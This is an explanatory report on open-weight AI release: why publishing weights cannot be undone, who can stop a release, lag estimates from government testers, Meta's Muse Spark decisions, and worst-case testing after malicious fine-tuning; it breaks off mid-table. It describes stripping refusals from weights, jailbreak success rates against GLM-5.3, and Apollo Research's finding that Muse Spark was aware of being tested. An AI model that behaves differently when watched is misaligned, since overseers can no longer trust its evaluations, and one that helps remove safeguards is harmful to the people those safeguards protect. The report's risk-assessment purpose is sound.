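# Managing the risks of open-weight AI models: who decides on release, whom to regulate, and what changes when development is decentralised

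## What open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model produces text by putting the user's words through a long series of multiplications and additions with these numbers. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the model predicts its training text well. Almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights. The software that runs them is mostly standard and free, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

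GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). In a compressed format that uses one byte per parameter, the file is about 744 gigabytes and fits on a hard drive from an ordinary shop. Running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several data-centre chips, which cloud companies rent out.

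Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, and someone else might fine-tune the same model on answers to questions its developer had trained it to refuse. Each result is a derivative, a modified copy that whoever fine-tuned it can publish or keep private.

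### From closed models to full open source

Openness comes in degrees. At the closed end, a developer keeps a model to itself or gives access to a few chosen users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders; *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this from inside the company. Hosted access reaches more people. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. Customers get the model's answers but never its weights. An open-weight release gives them the weights themselves. Full open source adds the training data, the training code and a licence with few restrictions, so outsiders can see what went into the model and rebuild it if they have the money.

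People often confuse the last two. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the "strongest open-source model" for coding, and journalists use the phrase just as loosely. For its next model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai offers downloadable files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with a few lines of code for running them and the company's own licence. The distinction matters a good deal to researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does, but it matters little for misuse, which requires the weights and not the training data.

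A model can go from hosted to open-weight within days. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the upload to Hugging Face on 5 November. Before the upload, Moonshot could still have switched the model off.

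### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, and whether it survives a release depends on where it is. Some safeguards are in the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. It is doubtful how much this achieved, because the version on Moonshot's API scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber skills, against 41% for its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to figures in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

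Other safeguards are outside the model, on the developer's servers. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), logs that staff can search for abuse, identity checks and bans. None of these comes with the download. A company that hosts an open-weight model may add its own, but nobody can make a private user do so.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the same distinction between "model-level" and "system-level" safeguards. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the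 model, because it tested only prompts. Someone with the weights can also edit out the refusals, a technique called abliteration.

### Why publication is one-way

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can detect misuse, cut off the user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, according to AISI, the developer permanently loses these options.

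An open-weight release cannot be undone, most obviously because people who have downloaded the model keep their copies. If Z.ai or Hugging Face deleted the download page, those copies would still work, and their owners could share them like any other large file.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, for example, its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, installed it on cloud servers they controlled and spent days trying to make it attack software, without sending a single request to Z.ai. A criminal group with the same hardware could do this without Z.ai seeing it either. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged when announcing GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were out.

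The developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope people install it. Ordinary software has the same problem, but most of its users want the patch because the flaw endangers them. A flaw that lets a model help with an attack endangers other people, and the users most likely to exploit it have the least reason to install the fix. Each derivative model also keeps the flaw until its own maker rebuilds it.

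The main benefits come from the same loss of control. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, can use the weights for work that no API allows. A firm can run the model without sending data to a provider, adapt it to its own tasks, and rely on it for years because no provider can alter or retire it. Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model closest to it in cyber skill, on tasks that both models solved every time. Local control sometimes helps defenders too. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after guardrails had blocked US frontier models from helping.

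### Training compute

Many laws decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs roughly twice as much again, another four.

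GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, and the formula requires the smaller number. If we assume 30 trillion training tokens, then C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 744 billion parameters would give 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is nearly nineteen times too high and easily enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

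Modifying a model takes far less compute than training it. By the same formula, fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one part in 300,000 of the original training compute. A compute threshold high enough to exempt small developers will therefore not apply to someone who modifies a large developer's model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

As of late 2026, Chinese companies lead in open weights. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) judged that Moonshot and Z.ai had the strongest reputations among them by June. On Artificial Analysis's general index that month, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was well ahead of the other open models, and the best from MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot were within a point of one another. Kimi K3 came out in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages from August. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion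 parameters, followed in the autumn. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, when Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. Willison ranks it second and Franzen fourth, but both give the same score. On that measure, the gap between open models and the best closed ones had almost disappeared.

Government testers have found larger gaps, though their published figures concern earlier models. In tests of hacking skills only, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI cares about the lag because defenders with access to the best closed models have about that long to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities may be available to anyone, without the same safeguards.

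CAISI has assessed four open-weight models. In May 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on overall capability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on cyber. Based on release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the frontier, though it gives scores rather than a lag in months. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

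Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Skills tested | Closed model it matched | Lag |
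| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
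| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber, preliminary | None named | No figure |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | None named | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

There are at least four different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind the frontier. CAISI estimates about 2 months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and 8 months overall. DeepSeek conceded 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI found a lag of 5 months on short cyber tasks.

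Most of the difference between 2 and 8 comes from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Both models scored above 90% on the competition mathematics tests, and scores that high leave little room to show a gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits the models of a particular period, so using one fixed set to track the gap over several years gives misleading results.

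CAISI gets round this with item response theory, a method from exam scoring, by treating models as students and tasks as questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares abilities with release dates. On its scale, 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

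Even so, CAISI's estimates of 8 months and then 6 do not prove that the gap is closing. The V4 Pro evaluation covered abstract reasoning, on which the model did badly, and the GLM-5.2 evaluation left that domain out. On the seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, the two open models score within the margin of error of each other. GLM-5.2's smaller estimated lag is probably due in large part to its cyber results and the change of domains. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, whereas AISI compares closed models with open ones. For now the two comparisons are nearly equivalent, but that would change if a US company released a strong open model.

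The gap also varies with the length of the task. GLM-5.2 trails by 4 months on AISI's short tasks and by nearly 7 on its long simulated attacks, where a model has to sustain a plan over many steps. V4 Pro did worse on the main simulated attack than AISI's headline range suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and had not been at the frontier when new. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. Kimi K3.1 Pro is uneven in another way. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scores 65.7 to Opus 5.5's 66.4 on a general test of command-line work, but 38.1 to 63.3 on the scientific version.

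Finally, a lag in months is a poor measure of how far behind open models are when the frontier advances in jumps. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber in June, but Claude Mythos Preview had arrived in April, and on a test of exploit-building CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Three months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, and "strong" does not mean equal to Mythos Preview, but their finding fits Barry's estimate well enough to suggest that even a large jump at the closed frontier gives defenders a lead of months rather than years.

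## Who can stop a release, and at what point

A decision point is a moment when an identifiable person or body can still stop, delay or change a release. An open-weight model normally passes through seven: the choice of data and scale, the allocation of computing time, the end of training, the first hosted access, the publication of the weights, the listing by a hosting platform, and the publication of derivatives. At the early points there is no model to test, and by the time there is one, the developer has paid for the training and may have promised customers a release date.

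### Before and during training

A developer's research leads and executives choose the data and the size of the model. They lose little by saying no at this stage, but they have to judge the risks from similar models. Meta, which made the open-weight Llama models and now makes a family called Muse, sets out a procedure for this in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Staff record a new model's expected capabilities, computing requirements and planned kind of release, which may be open. They then choose a "reference class" of comparable models and use it to anticipate the risks.

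Choosing training data carefully matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because it is the best chance to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. A developer can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, critics object that such methods either weaken useful capabilities or fail against people who try to get round them.

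Developers also need someone to provide the computers. At Meta, the company's own management decides this. A start-up needs investors and usually a cloud provider, and a research collaboration such as BigScience needs the consent of whoever runs the shared machine. Investors and computing centres are often the only outsiders who can refuse before the money is spent, but they know little more than what the applicant tells them. An investor who refuses gives up a possible profit, while a public computing centre loses very little if other projects want the machine.

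*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) groups funders and investors with developers, as people who make advanced AI possible, and leaves others to set safety thresholds. But funders do turn down open-weight projects, though mostly for commercial reasons. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, mentions labs that struggle to raise capital because they give their weights away. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, payable on delivery. Developers would then know the safety criteria before they started training. A developer whose model failed them could still release it, but would not receive the money.

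Meta tests unfinished versions of a model during training, so the end of training reveals less that is new. Its staff normally test a version without safety measures to find out how dangerous the model could be, and two senior officers then assign a risk level. Abandoning the model at this point would waste everything spent on training. A company with its own products seldom has to do so, because it can keep the weights private and sell or use the model as a hosted service.

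### From hosted access to copies

The developer's executives decide on hosted access, and they can undo the decision by switching the service off. Meta first gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users. By hosting a model, a developer can see how real people try to misuse it, which laboratory tests can only imitate. A developer that refuses hosted access at this point loses revenue and gives competitors time.

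The same executives usually decide whether to publish the weights. If they have left enough time, they can base the decision on both test results and a record of hosted use. Moonshot left less than two weeks between opening the API for Kimi K3.1 Pro and the date it had promised to publish the weights. It could still have withheld them, but only by publicly breaking its promise.

A hosting platform has much less power than the developer. Meta offered the weights of its first large open Muse model through Amazon, Google, Hugging Face and Microsoft, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If one had refused, Meta could still have used the other three or its own servers. A platform that helps prepare a launch may learn about the model in advance. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced support for that smaller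 model in several software libraries on the day of release, so its engineers presumably had access beforehand. They could have objected while the weights were still private, but Hugging Face would then have lost a popular launch to a competitor.

After a model's weights are released, anyone with a copy can decide whether to publish a derivative. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed, and thousands of such versions across all open models. The person who publishes one may know more about what it can do than the original developer does. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce, citing allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. A platform can refuse to list a derivative, but if its maker keeps it private, nobody has the chance to refuse it.

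### How Meta decided on Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. It ran Meta's assistant, and a few selected partners could try it through an API (Fortune, 2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

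The reasons are fairly clear from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April. Before safeguards, Meta rated the model "high" risk in chemistry and biology, partly because it did substantially better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta brought the rating down to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse, monitoring users' behaviour over long periods, and adding mechanisms to deter people who kept trying. The monitoring and deterrence would not have applied to downloaded copies. Meta also left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests, on the assumption that users had no access to the weights, so even perfect results would have supported only a hosted launch.

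Meta sets out its criteria in a framework, whose current version dates from 7 April 2026. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of several catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with modest skills succeeding at complex biological work. Meta may deploy such a model only after safeguards bring the risk back to "moderate or lower". A "critical" rating also limits further development.

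Some of Meta's criteria are numerical. If a model can solve at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests. For biology, Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round refusals. Meta says it may raise these thresholds for riskier models or deployments. For an open release, Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further, and its own staff train the model in the dangerous subject to see how capable it can become.

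Meta applies all this only to models it classes as "frontier". A model qualifies if Meta thinks it reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or about as capable as a model it has already found dangerous. A model also qualifies if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. By the usual formula, it would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, far more than the 30 trillion assumed earlier for GLM-5.2. Later stages of training count too, but a model of this design probably still wouldn't reach the threshold, so whether the framework covers it depends mostly on Meta's own estimate of its capabilities.

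At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk sign off on deployments. One passage of the company's framework lets either of them approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. This difference may not matter much in practice, because the Director works under the Chief AI Officer. Legal, policy and compliance staff took part in the review of Muse Spark, and Meta's board has general oversight of compliance. Employees who think the company has broken its framework can report this confidentially, but their reports reach the same two officers, among others.

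No outsider can veto a release under this procedure. Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate". One of them, the independent testing organisation Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined, and Meta published the finding. Such awareness could make good behaviour in tests misleading. Meta's follow-up found that it affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them concerned with dangerous capabilities or the launch decision, and Meta stood by the launch.

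Six months later, on 15 October, Meta opened the weights after all, releasing Muse Spark Open. Meta said that it had given this model additional safety training and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Before that, in July, Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted model, which was also rated "high" before safeguards, according to Meta (2026). In August it had published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model distilled from Muse, meaning trained to imitate it. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3.

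If Meta followed its framework, it must have concluded that the model stays at "moderate or lower" even after an outsider fine-tunes it. That is a strong conclusion, because the April and July models in the same family both reached "high" before safeguards. Perhaps the extra training resists fine-tuning unusually well, or this version knows less about dangerous biology. Meta put detailed results in the model card, the technical summary that comes with the download, and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders could check the full reasoning only after the weights were public.

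Meta discloses more than it used to. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised it for releasing its newest open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. The 2026 framework commits Meta to a report on every frontier release, though only "in a timely manner". Publishing the report a few weeks after release does little harm when the model is hosted, but for an open release Meta would lose little by publishing the full report first.

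### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it for biology and hacking, then compared it with other developers' open models and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the "High" capability level in the company's safety rules. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 and added little to what open models could already do. They write that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI had already postponed the release in July to do more safety testing, so even a company under competitive pressure can delay a release at the last moment.

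Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the risk against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without external oversight. The shifting baseline seems to be the more serious problem, because if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already public, every release makes the next one easier to approve.

Chinese developers have explained their release decisions less. According to the same essay, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Moonshot's public steps towards releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro do not show who signed off or what test result would have made the company stop. The Chinese state could intervene, since its 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models. But Özcan and colleagues found that those rules deal mainly with content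 control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for unexpected capabilities.

Withholding a model also achieves less if another developer has already published a similar one. In Meta's report on Muse Spark, for example, the model scored 50.0 on tests of the practical obstacles to making and using biological weapons, while an open-source model that Meta does not name scored 56.3. Both scored 92 on tests of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark did better on the chemical tests, by 66.7 to 53.3. Meta still had good reason to withhold the weights until it had tested them properly, but someone else had already published a model about as capable on these biology tests.

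### Why developers open or close their models

A company's decision to release a model depends mainly on how the company makes money. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as arguing that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", whereas it would for companies that sell access. Opening a model can also weaken those companies. When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Zuckerberg contrasted it with rivals that sell controlled access, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

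Zuckerberg also gives a principled reason in *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power and so superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. He may well believe this, but Meta's policy has changed a lot in a short time. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta kept Muse Spark closed the following spring, but had opened a version of it by autumn. Zuckerberg also plans in the essay to auction extra computing power to paying users. The old argument about revenue weakens as Meta earns more from selling AI this way. *Consensus Drift* reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are a common base for other people's work, was also signalling a more closed approach.

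Customers push for release, since many firms want the lower prices and local control that open weights give them. Hosting companies and hardware makers benefit too. Meta launched Muse Spark Open with several companies that host it for paying users, and advertised that the whole model could fit on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers.

University researchers release weights so that others can check and extend their work, and they get credit when others use it. Most universities have no hosted service through which to offer a model, so keeping the weights private would defeat most of the project's purpose. Universities also depend heavily on models that others have released openly. For example, the UAE's K2-Think, from the university MBZUAI and the company G42, builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

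Governments want models that work in their own languages and that no foreign company can withdraw. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift, a newsletter by a co-author of the index, reports that 43 of them have released their weights or announced that they will. Only three, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, are clearly closed. Of the 40 projects that disclose how they built their models, 23 build at least partly on someone else's open weights, most often Meta's Llama. Meta's decisions about whether to publish its weights therefore also affect what several governments can build. A government that has paid for an open national model will find it awkward to stop the release.

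Washington's main motive is competition with China. Hedlin argues that if the United States leaves the field, the world will use less safe Chinese models, and that the two governments would more easily agree on rules if both countries had strong open models to restrict. The first argument depends on American researchers finding safeguards that users cannot easily remove. If they fail, a large public programme would mostly produce more capable open models. The second argument does not depend on that breakthrough, but it requires the two governments to agree, and each has national reasons to keep publishing models until they do.

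### Acting before training or just before publication

The usual case for focusing on the moment just before publication is strong. This is the developer's last chance to prevent copies from spreading, and it knows the most about the model by then. Meta's decision in April to keep the weights of Muse Spark and run it as a hosted model shows how this should work. Meta lost some goodwill but kept the product. Before training, nobody could have made this decision well, because forecasts from comparable models are too rough to show whether a particular model will exceed human experts in laboratory work.

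But a late decision helps only if whoever makes it is willing to refuse. Suppose that a planned model has a probability p of turning out too dangerous to publish, and that the decision-maker would then refuse with probability q. Let B be the benefit of publishing a safe model, H the harm of publishing a dangerous one, and C the cost of training. Compared with cancelling the project, training the model and deciding later is worth

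(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)H − C

With the invented values p = 0.1, B = 1, H = 50 and C = 0.2, training is worthwhile only if q is above 0.86, so a fall in q from 0.9 to 0.8 would make the project do more harm than good. The formula leaves out the value of hosting a model that the developer decides not to release. For a company such as Meta this value is large, which strengthens the case for waiting and makes an honest refusal more likely. For a university or a national project that has promised open weights, it may be close to zero.

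Before training, people can cancel the project, but they can also filter the data, set aside money for testing with malicious fine-tuning, agree on which results would block publication, and avoid announcing a release date. Funders and computing centres can insist on these measures while the developer still needs their support. By the end of training, filtering the data is expensive, and the developer may already have announced a date.

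For a company with a hosted service, the decision just before publication probably matters most, if the company has done this preparation. For a university or public project without such a service, the allocation of computing time seems more important, because it may be the last point at which someone independent of the project can refuse without too much loss. A network that trains a model over the internet may have no single moment of publication, which further strengthens the case for acting early.

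| Decision point | Who holds the decision | Can they reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of data and scale | Research leads and executives, sometimes with conditions from funders | Yes, cheaply until training starts |
| Allocation of computing time | Management, investors, a cloud provider or a public computing centre | Yes, but the compute already used is lost |
| End of training | The officers who sign off on risk | Yes, they can train the model further or shelve it |
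| First hosted access | The developer's executives | Yes, by switching off the service |
| Publication of the weights | The developer's executives | No, once anyone has downloaded them |
| Listing by a hosting platform | Each platform for itself | A platform can remove the page, but not the copies |
| Publication of derivatives | Anyone who has the weights | No, once anyone has downloaded the derivative |

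## Testing what the weights could do after someone modifies them

Most safety tests use a model as its developer ships it, with its trained refusals intact. This is roughly the right test for a hosted model, because customers cannot change the weights. An attacker can change the weights of an open-weight model, so the same test gives only a lower bound on what the attacker could get it to do.

Let S(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ on a test of some dangerous skill, and let A be the set of modifications that a given attacker could afford. The number that matters for a release is the worst case:

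W = max S(a(θ)), over every modification a in A

Someone can always leave the weights unchanged, so the released model's score S(θ) can never be higher than W, and it may be far lower. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored about 0% as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified it, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

### What refusal tests measure

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve medicine or weapons), and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. These results come from The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which took them from TechCrunch.

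CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed, probably because some of its requests were openly malicious.

Both evaluations show how little effort a casual user needs to get past a model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues succeeded against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. These results matter much less for a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals from the weights, so even a 0% success rate would not have shown that the weights were safe to publish.

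Refusals can also hide a capability from the tester. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI ended up without a full cyber score for it. If an open-weight model refused as often, an attacker could remove the refusals and find out what the tester had missed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, researchers stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The resulting difference in dangerous capability, which they call the "safety gap", widened as the models got larger. Refusal scores therefore become more misleading as models improve.

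Strictly speaking, a test on a modified model also gives a lower bound, because testers try only some of the modifications in A and a cleverer attacker may find a better one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes such tests as providing "tighter upper bounds". The result works as an upper bound only if the testers are stronger than any attacker worth worrying about.

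### Choosing the harm and the attacker

A worst-case test starts from a specific harm rather than a broad field such as biology. The criterion in OpenAI's safety rules is whether a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats, so evaluators need to test laboratory troubleshooting as well as textbook knowledge. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. Testing for that requires long simulated attacks, because short puzzles leave out most of the work involved in a real attack.

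The tester then has to specify what the attacker can do and afford. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker. The last column of this table lists the tests each seems to require.

| Attacker | Abilities | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user | Runs the model with standard software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | The shipped model, with known tricks for getting round refusals |
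| Skilled developer | Fine-tunes or edits the model on one server with public tools | The model without refusals, and after light fine-tuning |
| Professional team | Can fully fine-tune the model and build agent software around it | The model after training for the dangerous skill, with good tools |
| Well-resourced actor | Has expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's | The model after large-scale further training on specialist data |

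Tse and colleagues think that the largest open-weight models are mainly at risk of misuse by well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and skill. They add that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts 7,000 models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. A test that assumes a novice working alone therefore misses an important case. For biology, a better assumption is a novice using a model that a machine-learning expert has already modified.

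Developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A single scale from weak to strong cannot show how the threat from a wealthy group with no biologist differs from that of a biologist who has no money.

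Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker profile before testing, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans. Otherwise a developer that dislikes its results can decide afterwards that the attacker was unrealistic. The scheme is a master's project at Tsinghua University, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better release decisions, but writing the profile in advance takes almost no effort.

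### Modifying the model and comparing it

The testers now modify the model as their chosen attacker would. They can remove its reluctance to help, train it to be better at the dangerous skill, or do both. They can also give it tools such as a web browser, and let it try the same task many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

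1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time on a task has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker using a private computer to search public software for flaws can make 100 attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably cannot. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on the harm being tested for, and testers should stop only when more effort no longer helps or when they have used as many resources as the attacker would have.

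Comparing the new model with other models shows what its release would add to what people can already get. The comparison is fair only if the other models have similar tools and have also had their refusals removed. Using weak comparison models overstates the new model's danger, and testing the new model poorly understates it, so a good report gives the likely direction of each error as well as the margins of error on the scores.

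### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of such testing. In it, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), and millions of dollars to spend on computing time. This attacker could collect data on harmful tasks but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. In Tse and colleagues' terms, this attacker is a professional team with a generous budget.

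OpenAI trained the larger of its two gpt-oss models to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology, and separately trained it on hacking challenges. It compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 with jailbreaks.

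| Biology test | Skill | Expert baseline | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
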